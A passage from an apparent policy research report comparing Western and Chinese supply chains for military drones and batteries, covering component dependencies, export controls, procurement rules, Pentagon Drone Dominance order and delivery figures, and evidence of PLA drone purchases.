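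Ownership complicates the comparison for batteries, as it does for robots. Chinese, Korean and Japanese companies make nearly all the world's cells, including most of those made in Western plants. Chinese companies supply more than half of the EU's electric-car batteries, partly from local plants such as the German one owned by CATL, the world's largest battery maker. In the United States their share is just over 5 per cent, and Panasonic and the Korean companies dominate. North American companies own more than 35 per cent of US battery-making capacity, excluding joint ventures with Asian producers, but they made only about 3 per cent of the batteries in electric vehicles sold in 2025. A government could direct a foreign-owned plant in an emergency, but it might struggle to run one if the foreign engineers went home.

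The West's position also depends on cell chemistry. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells are cheaper than cells containing nickel, which are mostly nickel manganese cobalt (NMC), but store less energy per kilogram. LFP made up more than 55 per cent of the batteries in electric vehicles in 2025 and over 90 per cent of those used for grid storage, and nearly all of it comes from China. Outside China, almost 80 per cent of electric-vehicle batteries contain nickel, so the West is less exposed to Chinese supply than the overall figures suggest. American plants are now moving into LFP, and in 2025 companies including Ford and LG Energy Solution switched more than 50 million kWh of capacity to it.

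China's position is stronger further up the supply chain. A cell stores energy by moving lithium between two electrodes, the cathode and the anode. According to the IEA, China produces almost all LFP cathode material. The IEA also lists graphite anodes and the precursors for NMC cathodes among the most exposed parts of the chain. Korea supplies a significant amount of finished NMC cathode material, but Western cell plants import most of their components from China. More than 70 per cent of the electric vehicles made outside China contain a Chinese battery or Chinese battery components, which gives China's export controls much of their force.

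### Cells for 100 million drones

A simple calculation shows how little of this industry drones would need. Suppose that a country wanted 100 million FPV drones in a year and that each carried a battery of b kWh. The cells would take up a share of world output equal to

100 million × b ÷ 2 billion = 0.05b

Battery size varies with the drone, so b is an assumption. Six cells of 3.7 volts and 4.5 ampere-hours together hold 0.1 kWh, a plausible pack for an FPV drone. The table also gives totals for half and twice that amount, and compares each total with US battery manufacturing capacity, which is about 260 million kWh a year.

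| Battery per drone | Cells for 100 million drones | Share of world output | Share of US capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 kWh | 5 million kWh | 0.25% | About 2% |
| 0.1 kWh | 10 million kWh | 0.5% | About 4% |
| 0.2 kWh | 20 million kWh | 1% | About 8% |

Under the middle assumption, the 100 million drones would need about as much battery capacity as 170,000 Chinese electric cars. The United States could, at least on paper, supply that with a small part of its own battery-making capacity. China's much larger capacity would therefore help it little in a contest to build drones, because both sides have many times what they would need.

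However, a battery cell made for a car may not suit a drone. An FPV drone has to lift its battery and drain it within minutes, so it needs light cells that release their energy quickly. More than 60 per cent of the cells in electric vehicles are prismatic, meaning rigid boxes that pack neatly into a car, and these come largely from Chinese producers. Many of them also use lithium iron phosphate (LFP), and their weight is a serious drawback in the air. Pouch and cylindrical cells are closer to what a drone needs. Korean companies adopted pouch cells as smartphones spread, and Japanese companies favour cylindrical ones. Much of China's lead is therefore in cells that would suit drones badly, while some American plants already make pouch or cylindrical cells, though in versions meant for cars.

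Portable electronics may be a fairer comparison than the whole battery industry, since phones and laptops also use small, light cells. They took less than 5 per cent of the world's batteries in 2025, while electric vehicles took more than 70 per cent, or 1.2 billion kWh. The total was therefore below about 1.7 billion kWh, and electronics used less than 86 million. Drones needing 10 million kWh would add at least 12 per cent to the demand from electronics. Suppliers could probably meet that within a year or two if they had the materials.

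The IEA's national shares cover cells of every size, so they do not show where drone-sized cells are made. Taiwan's drone makers rely on Chinese cells despite strong political reasons to avoid them, which suggests that other sources are scarce or expensive. If so, an American government that wanted 100 million drones would have to pay battery companies to convert car-cell lines to smaller cells, and that conversion would add its own delay.

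## Whose parts are inside the machines

Production counts list each drone under the country that assembled it, wherever its parts came from. Drones assembled in Taiwan count as Taiwanese, for example, although their makers rely on Chinese battery cells. Supply-chain tracing identifies who made the parts and who refined the materials in them, which gives some idea of how much of a country's output would stop if another country refused to sell to it.

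### How tracing works

The most direct way to find out whose parts are in a drone is to take it apart. The Pentagon requires this before it adds a drone to its Blue List of models that the armed forces may buy. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain*, assessors compare the parts they find with the maker's own list, and have found counterfeits, Chinese components and wiped chips of unknown origin. Even an honest maker may not know where its parts came from. *Drones*, a research paper for RUSI (Tollast, 2025), cites a US Commerce Department survey in which 44 per cent of companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese factories.

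Customs records cover a whole country's trade but miss goods that travel through a third country. Over six months, apparently the first half of 2023, Chinese companies shipped $14.5 million worth of drones directly to Russia, 72 times as much as they shipped directly to Ukraine. Yet in October 2023 Ukraine's prime minister said his country was buying 60 per cent of DJI's output. If he was even roughly right, nearly all of those drones reached Ukraine through resellers in other countries.

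Researchers can also ask the suppliers, but the answers depend on who gives them. Estimates of Ukraine's dependence on Chinese parts range from 38 per cent, from an industry council, to 85 per cent, from a large drone maker, according to an opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2026). For the United States, the best survey is War on the Rocks' *Mapping America's Domestic Drone Supply Chain* (2026), which counts the American companies that make each part of a quadcopter. It relies partly on companies' own statements that they comply with US law, and it doesn't measure how much they produce. The Pentagon may not know much more, since CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* reports that the department still lacks a clear view of suppliers below its main contractors.

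If China embargoed drone parts, a country's output would be limited by the part in shortest supply relative to the number each drone needs. A country that could get 100,000 frames, 100,000 cameras and 80,000 motors a year without China could build only 20,000 quadcopters a year, because each one needs four motors. A drone's average "Western content" is therefore a poor guide to how many could be built in an embargo. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Onshoring Autonomy*, a drone on the Blue List could qualify as a domestic product if American parts made up 65 per cent of its component cost. A drone that met this threshold could still be impossible to build without Chinese motors.

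### A small drone, part by part

One drone manufacturer Tollast interviewed singled out the motor as an especially fragile point in the supply chain. A drone motor turns because permanent magnets push and pull against coils of wire. The strongest magnets are made of an alloy of iron, boron and neodymium, one of the 17 rare-earth metals. According to CSIS, China makes about 90 per cent of the world's supply of these magnets. Another of Tollast's interviewees thought a buyer could insist on non-Chinese magnets, but at ten times the cost.

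Drones need very little of this material, however. By CSIS's figures, each small motor contains 5–15 grams of magnet, so a quadcopter contains 20–60 grams and a million contain 20–60 tonnes. Tollast expected European plants to make about 2,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2025. He and Michael Dewhirst, a drone expert, estimated that all the drones Ukraine and NATO countries have announced plans to buy could require 576 tonnes a year by 2027, or almost 30 per cent of that output. Most of the competing demand for magnets comes from cars and wind turbines. A turbine can use several hundred kilograms, and 300 kilograms is enough for 5,000 to 15,000 quadcopters.

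A government willing to take magnets from carmakers could therefore supply a large drone programme, at least for a while. The plants would still need metal, and China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). A hobbyist can wind a motor by hand, but Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that the hard part is making 10,000 identical ones at an acceptable cost.

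Batteries may be the worst dependency. In a submission to the US government, the National Foreign Trade Council, an American business association, called them the industry's most pronounced supply risk and warned that alternatives were scarce and prohibitively expensive (NFTC 2025). China makes more than 80 per cent of the world's battery cells, and CSIS estimates that it also processes about two thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70 per cent of its graphite anode material. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, cites analysts who think the United States would need at least five years to make enough lithium iron phosphate batteries for its armed forces. That may overstate the delay for small drones, which mostly need lighter cells.

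The flight controller is a circuit board that reads the drone's sensors and decides how fast each motor should turn, and the speed controller feeds the motors the right current. LB.ua's *Tougher than the NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a venture investor, puts China's share of the world's flight controllers at more than 75 per cent and its share of printed circuit boards at about 60 per cent, but cites no source for either figure. Tollast found that the boards are easier to replace than the chips on them. Ukrainian companies now assemble their own controllers, but some are close copies of a Chinese product and use similar chips. One professional called a processor from STMicroelectronics, a European company, the industry standard. The company has recently expanded its production in China to keep costs down.

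Cameras are less of a problem, unless they have to work at night. Sony supplies ordinary cameras and sensors for drones that comply with US rules, and it is moving 90 per cent of its camera production from China to Thailand. Thermal cameras, which work at night, need germanium lenses, and China dominates the supply of germanium. One interviewee told Tollast that a North American manufacturer was having "major issues" getting the metal. Ukraine makes its own thermal camera, but its images have about a seventh as many pixels as the 640 by 512 that experts consider the minimum for good quality. DJI once had a near monopoly on gimbals, the mounts that hold a camera steady, but Vietnamese and Taiwanese companies now make them too.

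DroneXL (2025) reports that China makes most drone radios and airframes, though it gives no percentage for either. Radios are hard to replace cheaply, because Taiwanese companies can pay up to ten times what DJI's Chinese suppliers charge for video transmission chips. Frames are much easier to replace. Many are made of carbon fibre, and the raw fibre comes mainly from Japan, the United States and China. CSIS warns that nobody can raise carbon fibre output quickly, but a simple drone can fly with a moulded or printed plastic frame.

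| Part | China's position | US makers, June 2026 | Main obstacle outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | About 90% of magnets | 16 | Refined rare earths, consistent mass production |
| Battery | Over 80% of cell output | About 10 | Small, light cells and refined materials |
| Flight controller | Over 75%, unsourced | 17, including software | Cheap chips of known origin |
| Speed controller | Dominant, no figure | No separate count | Cheap chips of known origin |
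| Camera | Dominant in thermal cameras | 16 | Germanium for lenses |
| Radio | Most of output | 17 | Cost of transmission chips |
| Frame | Most of output | About 36 | Carbon fibre, if demand jumps |

In War on the Rocks' counts of American makers, the harder a part is to make, the fewer companies tend to make it. More than three times as many companies make frames as make batteries.

### Skydio and the batteries

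China has already imposed a small embargo. In late 2024 it cut off battery supplies to Skydio, a leading American drone maker, because of the company's dealings with Taiwan. Skydio assembled its drones in the United States and avoided the Chinese parts that US law then prohibited, but it still had to ration batteries to customers. In April 2025 China put Skydio and ten other American drone companies on its Unreliable Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to The Droning Company's *China Swats Down American Drone Manufacturers* (2025).

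Skydio survived, and CEPA thinks it has stabilised its supply chain. The company has since committed $3.5 billion to American drone manufacturing over five years. This is encouraging, but Skydio was looking for new suppliers while most of its competitors could still buy from China. If China cut off every Western drone maker at once, they would all be bidding for battery cells from the same few suppliers.

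### Export controls in December 2026

China's wider controls apply to materials, and they have changed repeatedly. In April 2025 China began to require a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in high-performance magnets. In October it announced controls on five more, along with some battery and graphite materials, processing technology, and foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths. After trade talks with Washington, it suspended the October controls for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that China extended the suspension by two months on 9 November 2026, a day before it was due to end.

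A second set of controls dates from 2024 and applies only to the United States. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) that China has extended its suspension of the part covering germanium and several other materials. The suspension never covered the part that forbids sales of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users.

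| Chinese control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | In force |
| October 2025 package: five more rare earths, battery and graphite materials, foreign goods with Chinese content | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
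| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |

The evidence that the April licences still apply comes from Global Rift, a small newsletter, but it fits the official announcements, which extended only the suspension of later measures. The truce therefore helps civilian buyers more than military ones. An American company can again buy Chinese germanium for a firefighter's thermal camera, but the military ban should still stop it from buying the metal for an army drone. Neodymium itself is on neither rare-earth list. China could gain considerably more control over drone motors by adding it, though this would hurt its own magnet exporters.

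### Rules that exclude Chinese parts

The United States has been trying to end its dependence on Chinese parts. A 2019 law, part of the annual defence act (NDAA), stopped the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras, gimbals or operating software. It did not cover motors and batteries, the two parts that are hardest to replace, so approved drones could still contain Chinese motors, as DefenseScoop reported in November 2025. War on the Rocks describes this as a loophole that the government had only just closed by June 2026.

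The Pentagon's drone-buying programme now goes further than the law. Inside Unmanned Systems sets out its timetable:

- From August 2026, suppliers must assemble motors and battery packs outside China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
- From February 2027, the magnets and battery cells must come from outside those countries too.
- From August 2027, an American entity must host and control the flight controller's software, and the government must be able to audit it.

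Until February, a drone with Chinese magnets and battery cells can meet the programme's minimum standard. Its planners are betting that guaranteed orders will create suppliers that don't yet exist at scale. Inside Unmanned Systems lists magnet processing, motor winding and lithium-ion cells at competitive volumes among the gaps.

Civilian rules are looser. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio equipment, stopped authorising new foreign drone models and critical components. The Next Web reports that the decision froze 25 planned DJI products, worth about $1.5 billion in sales by DJI's estimate, and that DJI has sued. But Americans can still buy and fly DJI's existing models. According to UC ANR, the University of California's agricultural extension service, they can also import many Chinese motors, batteries and frames if the seller doesn't market them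 as drone components.

Tariffs add to the cost. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026) imposed duties from September 2026 of 25 per cent on most drones weighing up to 25 kilograms and 100 per cent on heavier ones and those with thermal cameras. A 25 per cent duty on further components takes effect in February 2027. The rate is capped at 15 per cent for products from the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but only if substantially all their critical parts come from the United States or listed allies. A Taiwanese drone with Chinese motors may therefore be charged the full rate.

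Europe relies more on targets and subsidies. The European Union wants at least 60 per cent of defence procurement to come from domestic sources by 2035. CEPA describes progress on common standards as slow. Some members have acted alone; Lithuania, for example, banned Chinese drones in 2024.

Drones and parts that comply with these rules cost more. Tollast found compliant flight controllers for a little over $90 and a matching speed controller for another $90, while a comparable Chinese pair cost $70. The extra $110 would add more than a fifth to the price of a $500 Ukrainian FPV drone, but only about 2 per cent to that of a $5,000 drone of the kind the Pentagon ordered in March 2026. Among complete drones with thermal cameras, an American Golden Eagle cost $14,800 in 2022 and a DJI Mavic 3T about $5,000. The two had the same image resolution and similar flight times, but the American drone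 was more rugged and had a more sensitive sensor.

For a rich army, then, price is probably a smaller obstacle than supply. The Cipher Brief reports that American companies cannot get enough compliant parts to meet demand. New suppliers are appearing, including the US Army. It now makes motors, frames and batteries at its own depots and arsenals, according to the Pentagon's contract management agency (DCMA). The Pentagon expects competition to lower its target price from $5,000 to about $3,000, even as production moves to the United States. If that happens, it will be good evidence that the exclusion rules raised costs only temporarily.

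### What China has to import

China also depends on foreign suppliers, but more for robots than for small drones. Sunny Cheung, a China specialist at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, told a US congressional commission that the main gaps are advanced AI chips, force sensors, lightweight materials and several precision mechanical parts (Cheung, 2025, *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*).

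One of these is the precision reducer, the gearbox in a robot's joint that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Nearly every joint of an industrial robot has one. The lightest kind, the harmonic reducer, uses a thin metal gear that flexes as it turns, which leaves almost no play in the joint. The Japanese company Harmonic Drive Systems has held about 80 per cent of the international market. Its main Chinese rival, Green Harmonic, had reached about 26 per cent of the Chinese market by the time of Cheung's testimony, though he thought Chinese products still lagged in precision and durability.

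Humanoids also need planetary roller screws, which convert a motor's rotation into the straight push that moves a limb. Japanese and European companies held about 90 per cent of the Chinese market for these in 2022. An American company, ATI, leads in the sensors that measure force in every direction at a robot's wrist or ankle. Cheung reports that Chinese versions are less sensitive and cope less well with overloads.

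Those shares are two to four years old, and Chinese suppliers have probably gained ground since then, because the government treats these parts as a priority. The growth in humanoid shipments also suggests that supply has kept up. Makers worldwide, nearly all of them Chinese, shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. If each had 14 harmonic reducers, as Tesla's Optimus does, the robots needed more than half a million. This shows that Chinese companies can get enough parts while trade is open, but not how many of those parts were Chinese.

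China depends much less on foreign parts for small drones. Their flight controllers use old, simple chips, and Tollast reports that a Chinese company now makes a comparable alternative to the European processor. More advanced drones carry a small computer that recognises targets, and the most powerful of these computers use chips from the American company Nvidia. Russian drones have flown with a cheaper Chinese computer instead. An embargo might therefore make China's autonomous drones less capable, but it probably wouldn't stop China from making drones.

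### What would survive a cut-off

Nobody seems to have measured how much production either side would keep if trade stopped completely, so any answer is a guess based on where the parts come from. Western drone makers could continue until their stocks of Chinese motors, cells and chips ran out. After that, well under half of Western small-drone output would probably survive the first year. Few companies avoid Chinese parts, and even the Pentagon's programme does not yet require them to. Stars and Stripes reports that only 5 per cent of the companies in Ukraine's industry council use no Chinese parts, though a rich country with smaller orders should be able to do better.

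Western drone production would be easier to keep going without Chinese parts because it is small. If the 60,000 drones that the Pentagon planned to order in September 2026 are all quadcopters, they need 240,000 motors and at most 3.6 tonnes of magnets, which a government could stockpile cheaply. Supplying millions of drones a year would require new factories for motors and battery cells, which the West would lack in a long war.

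If trade with the West stopped completely, China would keep nearly all its production of small drones and batteries, but its output of new robots would fall more. Chinese brands supplied 55 per cent of the industrial robots installed in China in 2025, and some of those must contain foreign reducers, so perhaps half of new installations, or fewer, would continue at first. The two million or more robots already in Chinese factories would keep working, and a factory robot lasts for years, whereas an army at war can use up its small drones in weeks. The break in trade would therefore reduce the West's supply of weapons long before it reduced China's ability to make them.

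## What armed forces have ordered and received

If trade between China and the West broke down, each side would begin with the weapons its armed forces already held. Records of military purchases give some idea of how many that is, but the figures come from different stages of procurement, mostly the early ones, when a defence ministry asks for money, signs a contract and places an order. The maker then ships the weapons, inspectors accept them, and soldiers learn to use them. A drone joins the fielded stock only near the end of this process.

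Armed forces can receive far less than budget requests and contract values suggest. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $75 billion for drones and defences against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Most of this was for a single office, whose budget would grow from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. Kommersant reported that Congress had still not approved the defence budget at the end of October. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, reports that the American company Perennial Autonomy won a $500 million contract for attack and interceptor drones. Because this is an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, $500 million is a ceiling, and the Pentagon is free to buy much less.

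Delivery announcements also need careful reading, because a total can combine different kinds of system. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems to its forces in the Middle East that year. Over 24,000 were counter-drone systems, which protect troops from enemy drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The rest were about 1,300 one-way attack drones and about 100 uncrewed boats and submarines.

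The buyer with these problems is unusually open, whereas China publishes some military tenders and awards but no running count of the drones its army has received.

### The Drone Dominance programme

Drone Dominance, the main American programme for buying small attack drones, lists its orders and deliveries on a public website. It has about $1.1 billion to spend and grew out of a July 2025 memo in which Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he wanted every squad to have small one-way attack drones by the end of September 2026.

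The programme has four rounds. Each begins with a contest called a Gauntlet, in which military operators fly the rival drones and score them. The Pentagon then orders from the top scorers, and the round ends when they have delivered. Companies that miss out can enter again later. Under the original plan, set out in the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, the number of suppliers would fall from 12 to five over the four rounds, while the order would grow from 30,000 drones to 150,000 and the price would fall from $5,000 to $2,300 each. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) was told at a hearing on the programme that American drones cost 5 to 25 times as much as Chinese ones, a much wider gap than the one AmCham Taiwan cites.

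The planned number of drones has fallen. The Army's article put it at about 340,000 over two years, and in March DefenseScoop (2026) still reported a goal of more than 300,000. The Department of War (the Pentagon's new name for itself) listed over 200,000 by 2027 on the programme's page. West (2026), who directs the Pentagon unit running the programme, set the deadline at January 2028 in written testimony. The most recent figure, from Bloomberg in October, is about 250,000 by the end of 2027.

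A shortage of money doesn't seem to explain the cut. The first round was worth $150 million, which leaves about $950 million. That would buy roughly 317,000 more drones at the Pentagon's current target price of about $3,000 each, enough for the original plan. The planners may doubt that the price will fall that far, or that American companies can make so many in time.

### Reconciling the first-round figures

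Published figures for the first round differ, but they can all be right because they describe different moments and one of them describes a plan. The plan was the Pentagon's announced order of 30,000 drones from 11 companies. Urbanski's RUSI commentary gives 22,320 ordered and fewer than 3,000 delivered. Roblin gives the same number ordered but 13,440 delivered.

Breaking Defense's *Under 'Drone Dominance' push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026) reports that in early June the programme's website listed 20,000 drones on order from ten companies. One of them, Neros, had shipped all 2,400 of its drones, and the others had shipped 560 between them. The total of 2,960 is almost certainly the source of the figure "fewer than 3,000". The eleventh company, Napatree, did not yet have a contract. Perennial later took its place, and a contract for about 2,300 drones would bring the total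 on order to 22,320.

| Date in 2026 | Ordered | Shipped or delivered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 30,000 (announced) | None | DefenseScoop |
| Early June | 20,000 from ten companies | 2,960, of which 1,040 accepted | Breaking Defense |
| Mid-2026 | 22,320 | Fewer than 3,000 | RUSI |
| 25 August | 22,320 from 11 companies | 13,440 | Roblin |
| Mid-September | No new count | Three companies finished | Kommersant |

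The gap between 22,320 and 30,000 is harder to explain. Roblin writes that each winner got a contract for between 1,500 and 3,000 drones, depending on its rank. Eleven contracts spread evenly over that range would total about 25,000, so the first contracts were unlikely to reach 30,000. But the Pentagon also promised extra orders to companies that delivered early, and in August it announced one for 2,000 drones from Neros. It may have held back the rest of the 30,000 for such orders. If so, the official statement in June that it had "ordered 30,000" was premature.

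Companies were to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. By 25 August, more than five months after the contest, they had delivered 60 per cent of the drones ordered. Neros, Ukrainian Defense Drones and Griffon Aerospace had finished, most of the others were about halfway, and the website listed no deliveries from Perennial. Deliveries had sped up a great deal over the summer, averaging a little under 4,000 drones a month between early June and late August.

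Delivered drones must still pass inspection, and in late August every drone from three of the companies, including the top scorer, Skycutter, was waiting for it. Roblin suggests that inspectors may have found problems with the parts or that the paperwork was slow. The Pentagon separately chose five companies as possible suppliers of explosive payloads, so a drone that has passed inspection may still need a warhead. Troops therefore had fewer than 13,440 first-round drones ready for combat at the end of August, perhaps far fewer.

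The website also omits some drones. Perennial has sold many of its Bumblebee and Hornet attack drones directly to military units, outside the programme. Neros also completed an earlier Army order, though the two other companies with contracts under that scheme had not finished theirs by March.

### The rounds still to come

In the second contest, held at Fort Carson, Colorado, in August 2026, operators flew 23 models from 19 companies. The results suggest that the drones had improved quickly. Harper reports that all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of the first-round drones had reached 10 kilometres. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Neros won one of the five places for long-range strike and one of the five for close-quarters fighting, so nine companies will share the work. They would have to make an average of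 about 6,700 drones each, more than three times the first-round average.

Perennial came first in long-range strike, although it had no recorded deliveries from the first round. The contest seems to give more weight to how well a drone flies than to whether its maker has delivered on time. This is a reasonable way to find good designs, but it makes the order total a worse guide to when the drones will arrive.

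To reach 250,000, the Pentagon would have to buy another 160,000 drones after the second round. The third contest is due in early 2027, about six months after the second, and the fourth about six months after that. If the fourth-round winners had five months to deliver, their drones would arrive around the start of 2028, even without delays. The Pentagon could therefore meet its target for orders by the end of 2027 and still be waiting for many of the drones.

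Kateryna Bondar, the drone researcher, told Texas Standard's *As small attack drones become vital in warfare* that American forces most urgently need drones for training and working out new tactics, and that they can treat the drones "as bullets". An army that trains seriously with one-way attack drones uses them up, so its stock will be smaller than the total it has received.

### The gap with Ukraine

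Travis Metz, the official who ran Drone Dominance, told the Reuters reporter Stone in July 2026 that he expected Ukraine to make six to seven million FPV drones that year, or roughly 500,000 a month. His programme would have ordered just under 200,000 in total by February 2027. At that rate, Ukraine would make as many in about 12 days, and would match the 13,440 drones that the Pentagon had received by late August in less than one day.

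Metz argued that the first 200,000 drones are the hardest because they require an industry that doesn't yet exist, and that growth will be easier after that. He saw no reason why the United States should not become the world leader. The summer's faster deliveries fit his account, but the second round will be a harder test because its drones are not allowed to contain Chinese motors. Metz thought "the vast majority" of the first-round drones probably did. Roblin blames the first-round delays mostly on a shortage of parts that satisfy American law. If companies fell behind while they could still use Chinese motors, they may struggle more without them.

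The Pentagon also invited six Ukrainian companies to the second contest to draw on their experience. They would have to move production to the United States to get future orders, and all six had formed or were forming joint ventures with American manufacturers. Ukrainian Defense Drones, one of the three companies that finished the first round, is the American partner of a Ukrainian mass producer and has a plant near Toledo, Ohio.

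### Talks with carmakers

The car industry is another possible source of volume. In April 2026 Reuters' *Pentagon approaches automakers, manufacturers to boost weapons production, WSJ reports* described wide-ranging talks between senior defence officials and companies including General Motors and Ford. Officials asked whether the companies could switch quickly to defence work. The talks had begun before the war with Iran.

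By November the Pentagon was looking to carmakers to expand drone production. According to a Wall Street Journal report, summarised by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon eyes automotive giants to expand US military drone production*, GM, Ford, the Canadian parts maker Magna and others would supply drone companies with parts such as engines, sensors and actuators (the devices that move a machine's joints or control surfaces). GM was considering whether to make drone motors, which would ease one of the worst shortages because carmakers know how to make identical parts in large numbers.

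The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not confirm its report. No company had signed a deal, and executives' reactions were mixed. *Pentagon reportedly in talks with GM, Ford* (Betz, 2026) gives profit margins as one obstacle. *Chinese Scholar Says Pentagon Talks With Automakers Expose Structural Strain* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) summarises a commentary by Zhang Guoxi, who suggests that carmakers need their engineers and capital for electric vehicles, risk a backlash if customers come to associate them with weapons, and cannot be sure that the next administration will keep buying. Zhang was writing in a state-affiliated newspaper that often points out American weaknesses, but these are ordinary business concerns and probably real.

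The talks have not added to the equipment in service, but they suggest that American officials don't expect the drone companies to reach wartime volumes by themselves. In one case, GM has already gone from talks to supplying parts, providing housing components for Patriot air-defence missiles in 2026.

### Europe's small orders

European orders are harder to add up because each government buys separately. One of the larger purchases is Poland's order for 10,000 Warmate drones. That is nearly half the number in the Pentagon's first-round contracts, although Poland has a far smaller defence budget than the US.

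European governments, though, have generally bought cautiously. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Cost, speed and scale* (2026) told the Financial Times in July 2026 that the big drone companies still had relatively small contracts and that "large-scale contracts are not coming through", which the analyst thought was holding back attempts to expand production. Companies risk bankruptcy if they build plants before they have orders, so governments that wait for the plants before ordering may wait for years. The Pentagon is trying to avoid this problem by ordering in increasingly large rounds, but Europe has no programme of the same kind and size.

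The European Union's largest commitment is to Ukraine's drones. In June 2026 it was finalising a two-year, €90 billion loan to Ukraine, including €6 billion for drones, according to CFR's *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*. The drone money is more than five times the budget of Drone Dominance. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister said his country's industry could make as many as 20 million military drones a year if its allies paid for them. Ukraine will use up most of the drones this money buys, so the loan will add little to EU members' stocks, but it keeps a large drone industry running in a neighbouring country.

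Small orders may also be sensible, because drone designs date quickly. A government that stockpiled drones in 2026 might find many of them obsolete by 2028. It could do better to buy enough for training and pay for the ability to make more. Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, seems to have had this in mind. The Jerusalem Post reported that he wanted an industrial base the Army could activate to make "however many drones we would need". For a government with that policy, a small fielded stock is partly a choice, and counting only weapons in service would underestimate its strength in a long war.

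But such a policy works only if the factories exist. The Pentagon's earlier attempt to buy drones in bulk, the Replicator initiative of 2023, was supposed to field thousands of autonomous drones by August 2025. According to the same report, the Pentagon had not given an update on the initiative.

### What China's army has bought

Researchers have to infer the purchases of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, from scattered evidence. The most systematic source is the notices the PLA publishes when it awards contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected 2,857 notices for AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024 and found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one of the contracts.

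Older defence companies and institutes still lead this market, but CSET concludes that newer civilian suppliers also matter. Nearly three quarters of the 338 winners it examined more closely were companies that reported no state ownership. Both findings can hold if a few state-owned groups win many contracts each and many private companies win a few. The study is good evidence that the PLA buys from civilian technology companies, but it can't be used to count drones. A contract for AI software and one for a thousand drones would each appear as one notice, an order for simple drones without AI might not appear at all, and secret contracts would be missing.

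Tender requests show what the PLA wants before it buys anything. Three of the center's researchers reviewed thousands of them and found interest in drone swarms, uncrewed combat vehicles and ship tracking, among many other things, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI*. *Civilian Skies, Military Ties* (2026), by the intelligence company Datenna, traces the procurement activity since 2021 of companies that exhibited at China's Drone World Congress in both 2024 and 2026. It concludes that the event is probably an important way for civilian drone companies to become military suppliers.

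Evidence of drones in service comes mostly from sightings and from studies of how the PLA organises its units. According to Defense One (2025), the TB-001, a large attack drone, has flown near Japanese airspace several times, so it is probably in service with the command responsible for Taiwan. Its maker, Sichuan Tengden, is formally private, but a former senior official of a state aircraft group founded it. Narang, an Indian brigadier, writes that the PLA had added drones to its combined-arms battalions, which mix infantry, armour and artillery, before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 (Narang, 2025). Neither source gives the number of drones in service.

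Exhibitions and advertisements are weaker evidence, because the PLA may not have bought a product that would suit it. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026), a short study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, examines products that Chinese companies showed or advertised, including a radar-absorbing coating, a data link with a range of 100 kilometres and a module that lets an FPV drone recognise its own targets. Hosford argues convincingly that such products have few civilian buyers. But he describes the small company that makes the module as "likely hunting for" PLA contracts, which implies that it may not have any. Defense One (2025) similarly describes JOUAV, a company whose drones and software could turn a fishing boat into a military lookout.

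Narang takes the robot ground vehicles in Beijing's September 2025 military parade as an official announcement that the PLA had adopted them. That is plausible, since armies usually parade what they own, but a parade needs only a handful of machines, so it doesn't prove that the vehicles are in service.

| Machine | Kind of evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones in combined-arms battalions | Study of PLA units | In service, number unknown |
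| TB-001 attack drone | Repeated sightings | Probably in service, number unknown |
| Robot ground vehicles | Parade, September 2025 | Adopted, perhaps in small numbers |
| AI-related goods and services | 2,857 award notices | Purchases, but not of how many machines |
| Swarm of 96 drones under one person | Maker's claim on state television | A demonstration |
| Target-recognition module for FPV drones | Product advertising | An offer for sale |
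| Four-legged robot with anti-tank missiles | Arms fair, February 2026 | An export product |
| Changying-8 heavy transport drone | Cargo-drop trials, November 2026 | A prototype under test |

Unitree's case is also disputed. Urbanski counts it among the commercial companies that have become PLA suppliers through China's system of incentives, certificates and procurement websites. He doesn't say how many robots the PLA has bought from Unitree, and the number could be tiny.

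The published research is consistent with a Chinese stock of either 20,000 or 500,000 small drones. The PLA can probably get camera drones more easily than any other army, possibly without a special contract. But it isn't fighting a war, and Chinese planners, like Western ones, have reason to avoid stockpiling drones that will soon be obsolete.

### Larger weapons

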